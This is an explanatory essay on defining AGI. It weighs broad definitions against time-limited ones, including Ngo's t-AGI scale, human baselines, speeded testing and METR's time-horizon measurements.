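# How broadly to define AGI: everything humans can achieve, or what they can do under time pressure

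## What AGI means and what the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are general in the way human abilities are. People have used the phrase for nearly thirty years without agreeing on how much such a system must be able to do. In September 2026 the disagreement became major news. On September 3 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

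Neither Brockman nor Huang said what would count as AGI. Brockman thought "we're there", but *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether the model qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Huang had already announced AGI in March that year, pointing to the success of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone made no sense, since AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. This is a strange use of the term, since "general" means not limited to certain tasks. The AGI Society, a research society for the field,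 examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either.

Without a standard, two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason arguably supports only the weaker claim that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently gone further, dismissing AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

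### History of the term

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in more or less any industrial or military operation. The paper had little influence on AI researchers. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining the term in 2002. Gubrud had used it earlier, but it began to spread at about that time. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a research community, and he and Legg apparently did not know of Gubrud's paper.

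The people who introduced the term AGI wanted a contrast with programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of the field's original goal, a broadly capable machine. The new name was meant to bring that goal back. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as an insult to everyone else, and she points out that work on "narrow" problems such as games later helped the whole field. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a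 nutcase".

Goertzel's early definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. It does not mention humans; the comparison with people came from others. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who preferred the term "human-level AI", proposed an "employment test" in 2005 that measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. Legg also came to use humans as the standard, explaining in 2023 that people are the most natural "reference machine" for measuring how complex a task is.

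The most influential definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This points towards something measurable, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a taxonomy of AGI definitions, treats it as a clear case of a value judgement in technical-looking language, because it ranks paid work above other kinds. Johnson adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions. A parent who looks after a child at home does the same work as a nursery employee, but only the employee's work appears in wage statistics. The charter also leaves open whether outperforming people means doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. OpenAI has also used a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops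 the economic criterion and is even vaguer.

That second wording comes close to a different idea, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence but treated them as distinct, and Musser reports complaints that people now conflate them. Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word) were general but not very good. Astra and its rivals descend from such programs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model trained on this one task becomes able to attempt an open-ended range of others. In his view, AGI arrived years before Astra,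 when machines acquired language. His position is coherent, but it drops any requirement that the machine be as good as a person.

### What "human-level" leaves open

Anyone who calls a machine "human-level" takes a position on which abilities count, which humans set the standard, and under what conditions those humans work. Johnson asked similar questions about the phrase "generally smarter than humans": smarter at what, than which humans, under what conditions, and with what tools?

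Definitions of AGI used to include physical abilities. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Machines turned out to be much worse at physical tasks than at arithmetic or chess. This pattern, in which what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox. Mitchell says that as researchers realized this, they dropped physical tasks from the common definitions and spoke instead of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

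A cognitive task consists of taking in, processing and producing information, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract or finding the fault in a program. The boundary is unclear, and *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether negotiating a salary or falling in love counts. It is also not obvious that physical tasks should be excluded. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that *Levels of AGI*, an influential framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves them out without giving a reason, although a test of coffee-making is no harder to specify than a test of reasoning.

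Comparisons between AI and humans also differ in which humans they use. The human performance that an AI system is compared with is called the human baseline, and a usable baseline states who took the test and how. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, compared Astra with its median human player and counted the actions each needed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence refers to a typical human and most human professions. The DeepMind framework starts lower, with an unskilled human, and goes up through several levels of expertise. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who doubted Brockman's claim, used an eight-year-old as his comparison and expected to find trivial things that a child can do and Astra cannot.

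If the baseline is the median adult, who cannot read a brain scan or write a compiler, a machine can beat it on specialist work and still be useless. No human has ever met a baseline set by the best specialist in every field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that any human is general in the required sense, saying that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural".

The conditions are the easiest part to overlook. Neither OpenAI's charter nor Nilsson's employment test mentions them. Yet what a person can do depends heavily on how long she has, what equipment she has, who she can work with and what knowledge earlier generations left. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observes that a high-school student who passes calculus does something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He sees no reason to think the student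 is more intelligent than they were. Humanity has accumulated more knowledge and changed what it teaches. Anyone who defines AGI as "as capable as a human" therefore has to decide whether that human can draw on this accumulated knowledge.

The question of time came up as early as 1947, when Alan Turing described a machine that could do any job a "human computer" (a person employed to calculate) could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time. The clerk could eventually do the same work, so whether the machine is more able or only quicker depends on whether the clerk has a deadline. The same question arose more recently when Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he could not do on his own, only faster. By that account, Astra beats what he could do in an afternoon but has yet to go beyond what he could do with unlimited time. He also thought it still lacked a creative spark.

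### Two definitions

A time-limited definition of AGI compares the system with humans who have a fixed, usually short, time to do each task. A broad definition requires the system to be able to do whatever humans can achieve with time, collaboration and resources.

In ten minutes, with pencil and paper, a good mathematician can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers or solve a textbook exercise. In ten years, she can learn a neighbouring field, abandon several approaches, invent a concept she needs and ask colleagues to look for mistakes. Andrew Wiles could not have produced anything like his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a ten-minute test in 1986. He worked on the problem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. Reviewers then found a gap, and he needed roughly another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to close it.

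Suppose a program matches good mathematicians on every proof they can write in ten minutes. For proofs, it meets a definition of AGI with a ten-minute limit. The wide definition also requires the proofs that took years, and whether the program can produce those has to be tested separately.

The less familiar reverse case is a program that needs a week for a textbook exercise but, over decades, proves everything mathematicians have proved. It fails the time-limited comparison completely if it gets the same ten minutes as the people. But it may well meet the wide definition, depending on whether that definition also limits the machine's time. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, so the wide one is not just the time-limited one with harder questions. Anyone using these definitions has to say how much time the machine gets as well as how much the people get.

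### Reinforcement learning

With time and collaboration, people have built machines that learn. One method for building them, reinforcement learning, has a particular role in the argument over the wide definition. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes the situation and takes an action, and the environment changes and returns a reward, which is a number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

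A very small game shows the mechanism. A counter stands on the first of five squares in a row. Each turn the agent moves it one square left or right (a move left from the first square does nothing). Reaching the fifth square earns one point and ends the game, and no other move earns anything. The agent keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of square and move, all zero at the start. After each move it corrects the relevant estimate by this rule:

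new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate on the next square − old estimate)

In the first game, every estimate is zero, so the agent moves at random until it happens to move right from the fourth square and earns the point. The estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second game, the agent again moves at random until it moves right from the third square. This takes it to the fourth square, where moving right already has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for moving right from the third square becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The agent then moves right again and wins, which raises the estimate for the fourth square's move to 0.75. Over further games, the value spreads back along the row until moving right has the highest estimate in every square. The agent has then learned to always go right, without anyone programming that rule.

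People wrote the rest. They devised the correction rule and chose the 0.5, which sets how fast the estimates change, and the 0.9, which makes a distant point worth less than a near one and so favours short routes. They also decided what earns a reward, which is easy to get wrong. An agent that gets a point for every move instead of for finishing will learn to move back and forth for ever. A game like Go has far too many positions for a table, so designers train a neural network to produce the estimates. They must also decide how often the agent should try a move that looks bad in case it is good. The same method works for language models, where the agent is the model, the actions are pieces of text and the reward might be a point for a correct answer.

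Legg had this framework in mind when he and Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Designing such an agent is a different task from acting as one. A competent programmer can write the five-square version in about ten minutes. Teams of researchers took years to build the agents that mastered Go and other hard games, using large amounts of computing power and drawing on decades of published work. Under a wide definition, an AGI must be able to do that design work too.

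## What a time limit reveals and hides about human ability

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. A pure speed test has so many easy items that most people run out of time, and the score is the number they complete. A pure power test gives people ample time, usually for items that become hard, and the score depends only on how many answers are right. Most tests in use fall between the two. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, a study of time limits and the gender gap in mathematics, calls a test "speeded" if most people cannot finish it in time, although their score still depends on correct answers. A low score on such a test can mean that a person could not solve the later items or never reached them.

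### Speed and accuracy

The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which she has an even chance of succeeding "in infinite time". *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* treats this definition as the ideal behind power tests. In practice, nobody needs infinite time, because people get more right as they slow down, but the improvement eventually levels off. A tight limit makes them stop before that point, so they trade accuracy for speed.

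Two people can have curves of different shapes. Suppose the chance that someone solves a certain kind of puzzle within t minutes is

chance = c × (1 − e^(−t/s))

Here c is her chance with unlimited time, and s measures how slowly she approaches it (after s minutes, her chance is about 63% of c). Ruth is quick, with c = 60% and s = 2. Karl is slower but has a better chance given enough time, with c = 90% and s = 10.

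| Time per puzzle | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 38% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 55% | 35% |
| 11 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 86% |
| No limit | 60% | 90% |

Ruth does clearly better than Karl with five minutes per puzzle, but Karl does clearly better with thirty. A program that answers immediately and gets 58% right beats both of them at five minutes and loses to both at thirty, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

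These numbers are invented, and such reversals may not be common. Gonthier's 2023 review, *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, finds that scores on timed and untimed versions of the same reasoning test correlate very well, so a reasonable limit often does little harm when ranking people. But even if a limit lowers every person's score by a similar amount and so preserves their ranking, a machine that needs only a second gains on all of them.

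Gonthier also ran an experiment with Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of increasingly hard patterns. A time limit made people hurry from the first item, even though it left everyone enough time to finish at leisure. They were less confident and used worse strategies, and their accuracy fell by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35). The loss remained when Gonthier controlled for the time they spent on each item, so the pressure itself seems to have changed how they thought.

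Time pressure could affect performance in several ways. In one model of decision-making, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, and pressure makes them lower the threshold and skip the checking. They may also eliminate options that look wrong instead of working out what the missing piece must look like. People normally learn during the test, because the rules they discover on easy patterns help with hard ones, but one study in Gonthier's review suggests that time pressure disrupts this learning.

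More able people tend to slow down on hard items. In the experiment, the time limit shortened their response times more than other people's, but it did not lower their estimated ability by more.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. An English speaker who hears "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped" will probably fail to understand it because her working memory is overloaded, even though she knows every rule of grammar in it. If she fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because she never learned the language, she does lack the knowledge.

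Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that AI researchers had neglected the distinction between what a system does and what it is capable of, while people who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare for longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats in mid-air. They drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Separating performance from competence can also support the conclusion that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

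Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be similarly "species-fair". Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or, where neither makes sense, give each a version of the task that suits it. Giving people the machine's limits explained why image-recognition programs confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

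A time limit is a constraint of this kind. Even if a person and a computer both get ten minutes, the computer can do far more in that time than it could at a human pace. Firestone mentions a similar problem with game-playing programs that react faster than any person and see the whole map at once. He was concerned with whether machines process information as people do and did not discuss AGI, but his argument implies that a timed human score is a lower bound on what people can do. Someone who solves a problem in ten minutes has the ability to solve it, but someone who fails may only have needed longer. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can likewise hide what a model is capable of.

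### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed how much a very short time limit can matter in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. An adversarial example is an input, often a photograph, altered slightly to make a program misclassify it. At the time, most researchers thought that such alterations had no effect on people. To test this, the team took ten image-recognition networks and gave each a filter that blurs pictures roughly as the human eye does. They then computed changes to photographs that would make the networks mistake cats for dogs, spiders for snakes, and broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse for each pair. The changes were visible but too small to alter what an unhurried viewer would call the picture.

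Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. They then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers also added the same changes upside down, which makes the picture equally noisy but hardly affects the networks.

Most viewers were tested on more than one pair of categories, so there were 91 combinations of viewer and pair. Viewers were less accurate on altered images than on clean ones in 69 of these combinations, and less accurate on altered images than on the upside-down control in 61. The effect was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same sessions in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and they put the rise in the error rate over the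 control at four to nine percentage points. The changes did more than blur the image. In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues showed, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers, and people picked the targeted animal more often than chance.

Viewers given more time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to act during a brief flash, may correct the first impression. In a later, untimed test with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues still found errors on 13.5% of altered images, against 8.9% of controls, though the changes may just have covered up useful parts of the picture. They then showed people two versions of one photograph, altered in different directions, and asked without a time limit which looked more like a cat, for example. In the subtlest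 case, where no pixel changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version that the networks scored higher 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. So people share a slight bias with the networks even without time pressure, and the short exposure probably made it much easier to see.

The networks in the 2018 experiment are obsolete, but viewing time still affects how people compare with AI. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. People saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question before or after seeing it. When they saw the image briefly and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When they read the question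 first and had no time limit, they got 81.0% right and only six models beat them, so whether the other seven count as better than humans depends on which human score is used.

Even 81% probably understates what people can do, because participants could not zoom in and some questions concerned tiny details in large images. On such questions from the V* benchmark (a standard set of test questions), people reached only 60.6% in the best condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the original test used more questions and a different format. But the 38-point gap is three times what people gained on V* from having unlimited time and seeing the question first. If the missing zoom explains most of the gap, it lowered scores on V* more than the time limit did.

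### Testing without tools

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues that intelligence belongs to a person together with her tools, and that it makes little sense to ask how intelligent she is without them. The human brain has changed little over the last 50,000 years, but in that time people have acquired writing, mathematical notation, libraries and scientific institutions. Krakauer applies the same standard to AI. His paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks that developers designed for models working without tools. Current models run code and search the web, and he writes that testing them without these tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence "by forbidding them to write anything down".

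However, there is a good reason to take tools away. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches. They also point out that counting tools as part of the system is a bit like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They still recommend testing whole AI systems, including any built-in tools, and giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

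I think both sides are right about different questions.

There is no reason to take away notebooks when testing whether a machine can do what people do, since people don't do mathematics or engineering without them. Removing aids makes sense for a psychologist studying memory, who has to keep subjects from using a search engine.

### How researchers collect human baselines

Many published human baselines leave out the test conditions. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one stated a time limit. Readers can't tell from such reports whether the original studies were careful. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI systems can do in chemistry and biology, developers should report how many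 people were in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and the conditions they worked under.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Participants get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and researchers then see where the system falls in the human distribution for each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Speed is not one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but the framework measures it separately because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. This design shows how a system compares with ordinary adults, but it is much less useful for finding the limits of human ability. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would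 capture the full human range. Even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build AI agents for businesses. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. On most tasks, the benchmark's own agent, averaged over three runs, scored below the better of the two people. Comparing an average with a best attempt favours the people somewhat, but letting them use AI matters more. They can always hand in what the assistant produces, so this baseline mostly measures what people add to AI. It realistically reflects how programmers work in 2026, but it is a strange standard for deciding whether AI has caught up with humans.

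### Whether to set a limit

The practical case for time limits is strong. Some of Gonthier's participants spent more than an hour trying to solve every item in a single Raven's test, and paying experts to work on something for months would be far more expensive. Without a limit, scores also depend on how much free time people have and how motivated they are to keep going. Longer tests also let people rely more on books, software and colleagues, so measuring an individual's ability requires a fairly short limit.

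Speed can also be part of an ability. Driving, for example, requires recognising hazards in time to respond. Some psychologists treat mental speed as a component of intelligence, and the definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues includes processing speed as one of ten abilities. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that people with higher intelligence scores consistently process information faster. But many of the studies behind this finding used timed reasoning tests, and Gonthier warns that timing both the reasoning and speed tests can inflate the correlation between them.

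The objection to time limits is that they exclude some of the most important things people do. Raven's matrices were originally an untimed test, and Gonthier quotes a remark comparing the timed version to a high-jump contest in which everyone must start at the lowest bar and stop when time runs out. The best jumpers would never reach the heights that set them apart. Short limits suit research and engineering even less, because these depend on learning, revision and invention, as Wiles's proof did. Richard Ngo's t-AGI makes the limit explicit by specifying how long the human experts get, but a short limit still excludes this work.

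This objection seems decisive against defining AGI by short tests alone. But nobody can run a controlled ten-year baseline with a representative sample of adults, so evidence about what people can do with that much time has to come from historical records, which mostly cover successes. We know that someone proved Fermat's Last Theorem after seven years of work, but not how many equally able mathematicians would have failed in the same time.

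## AGI measured against a human with a fixed amount of time

A definition of AGI can leave the time limit as a variable. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, took this approach in a blog post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who are given time t for each task. A system can therefore be a one-minute AGI without being a one-hour AGI, and people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can debate the size of t instead.

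### The scale from one second to one year

Ngo gives examples of what a system would have to do better than experts at each level.

| Time the experts get | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognising objects, telling whether a sentence is grammatical, knowing what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
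| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | "Basically everything" |

In 2023 he thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

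Let H(x, t) be the median expert's result on task x in time t, and let A(x) be the system's result. The system is a t-AGI if A(x) is better than H(x, t) for more than half of all cognitive tasks.

Taken literally, this definition is too easy to meet when t is short. An expert can make no progress on founding a company in one second, so any program that drafts half a business plan beats her. The comparison only makes sense for tasks that a person can do in about time t, like those in Ngo's examples. But with that restriction, a system could qualify at a longer time without qualifying at a shorter one. It could develop apps better than experts who have a day, and still be worse than people at recognising objects at a glance. One reader asked how to classify a system that was a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. Another replied that the classification should depend on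 the majority of tasks, but that Ngo would need to specify what counts as a cognitive task, perhaps by having a language model generate a sample.

Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. He thinks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is not even well defined. Each task has its own experts, so a t-AGI must be much broader than any individual, although it does not have to beat the best specialist in each field. He doubts that the exact threshold of expertise makes much difference.

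Ngo's framework sets a time limit only for the humans. It sets aside how long the AI system runs and how many copies run at once, and Ngo described it as comparing what AIs can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a bounded amount. A program that needs a week for an exercise that a mathematician does in ten minutes would therefore pass at ten minutes. Ngo expects this to matter little in practice, because he thinks a system that can do a task at all will almost always be able to do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. That is plausible for writing an article but less obvious for research, where an AI system can keep improving its result by making more attempts.

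### Projects that take longer than a year

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks longer projects almost always break down into subtasks that people can do without knowing the full context, though he grants that the context often helps. His example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which seems to me a hard case for his view. A specialist can check one of the smaller results in the finished proof without following the rest, but Wiles did not have the list of those results when he started, and finding it was a large part of the work. In 1994, he repaired a gap in the proof when he realised that the method that had failed could rescue a different one, which he had abandoned about three years earlier. A mathematician given only the broken step as a one-year assignment would have been much less likely to see this.

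Ngo could reply that Wiles might have written everything down each year and handed the project to a successor. Large engineering projects do survive changes of staff. But the successor would need to absorb the full context, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ngo also extends the framework to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. Even a (t,1)-AGI is more demanding than a t-AGI, because it has to beat the best individual and not just most experts. When Ngo thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. He expects systems to become superhuman at short tasks long before they reach this level. The first 100-minute AGI should already be far better than any human at one-minute tasks.

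One reader objected that eight billion people cannot collaborate on a task for a year. This is true, and nobody will ever run that comparison, but comparisons with smaller groups are more practical. A company could roughly compare a system with teams of ten people who have a month. It is harder to say how the number of people (n) trades off against the time they have (t). Seven mathematicians starting in 1986 would not necessarily have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a year, because much of what Wiles did depended on what he had already tried.

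### Learning before and during the task

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defines AGI by everything humans can achieve with time, collaboration and resources. He objected to measuring AGI against a human with a fixed amount of time because an expert's quick answer can rest on years of work. For example, Ed Witten, a leading string theorist, could give one-second answers to many string theory questions that were far beyond any AI in 2023. A chess grandmaster who looked at a position for one second would have easily beaten GPT-4. Byrnes suggested adding a condition that the human starts the task knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

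Ngo replied that most human knowledge is on the internet, so such questions would have to be cherry-picked. Byrnes then proposed asking Witten to pose and answer a question about string theory that no AI could answer. Ngo countered that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated mathematical problem. Byrnes called this cheating because a human might solve the problem with more time, whereas if GPT-4 could not answer Witten's question in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in a thousand years. Ngo did not see this as an objection, because the framework was meant to compare unlimited machine time with limited human time.

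I think Ngo and Byrnes wanted to know different things. Ngo's definition measures how well a system does against people working under a time limit. Byrnes was asking whether the system lacks an ability that people have, and a comparison that limits people's time can easily miss such a gap.

Byrnes's other example was the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He spent a month or two developing a large set of concepts for thinking about that device alone. Afterwards, if someone suggested a laser with a lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences, even if no one had raised the question before. He was impressed by the month or two of learning that made the quick answer possible.

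Ngo answered that a month of original lidar research is a one-month task, so his framework predicts that it requires a one-month AGI. Asking an AI the specific questions that this expert has been studying would be an unfair comparison. This works as a defence of the definition, but it means that t does not measure how long the experts trained before the task began.

Byrnes also doubted that all one-month tasks are similarly hard for AI. He guessed that AI would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month, if it could not already. But he thought a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond" large language models and would require new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect. He also thought Byrnes underestimated how hard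 the summary was, because an expert who spent a month on it would explore a rich set of concepts too. He thought AI would take significantly longer to match that quality than to produce something passable.

Another reader raised what is probably the strongest objection to stopping at a year, which is that some tasks take people longer, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for people as new professions arose. Ngo does not seem to have answered this. Treating the courses in a medical degree as separate subtasks for different people would not answer it, because each course relies on what the student learned in earlier ones.

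### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also predicted, among other things, that by the end of 2025 neural networks would more likely than not be able to design, code and distribute whole apps on their own, except for the most complex ones. By then, coding agents could build and publish a simple app from a description, so this prediction was basically right.

He predicted that AI systems would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, and he was wrong, but not by much. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 66% in November 2025, compared with about 72% for people. He also expected AI systems to make coherent five-minute films, but the leading video models of late 2025 made clips that lasted seconds, and people still had to assemble them into longer videos.

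Ngo's predictions about what AI would not do held up better. He expected the best humans to still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a professional 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to its note on the limits of such estimates (METR, 2026). That is far short of what Ngo described. He also expected the best humans to stay ahead in scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, although neural networks would have proved at least one. Both parts were right at the end of 2025, though the first did not stay right for long. An example of the second is Harmonic's system Aristotle, which proved a version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems that November.

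Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also discussed how fast t would grow. Ngo's "very haphazard" guess was a factor of ten every year and a half, which meant AI would do coherent work over several days in six or seven years. Kokotajlo expected growth to accelerate, partly because AI would speed up AI research. His median projection was 100 seconds in 2025 and 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, in 2026, meaning that AI would be able to do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of that length. It is hard to say whose numbers were closer, because nobody has measured t across such a wide range of tasks and the best measurements cover mainly software.

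### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR usually reports it at 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The version of the collection METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks.

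METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR could not obtain a valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

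The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance p that it succeeds on a task that takes humans t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Fitting means finding the values of a and b that best match the system's successes and failures. A larger a means a more capable system, and a larger b means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

Suppose a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 for some system. At p = 50%, the left side is ln(1) = 0, so log₂(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and the system's time horizon at 50% reliability is t = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At p = 80%, the left side is ln(4), or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7, and the time horizon at 80% reliability is about 26 minutes. On the same curve, the system has a 24% chance of completing a task that takes people eight hours.

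The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

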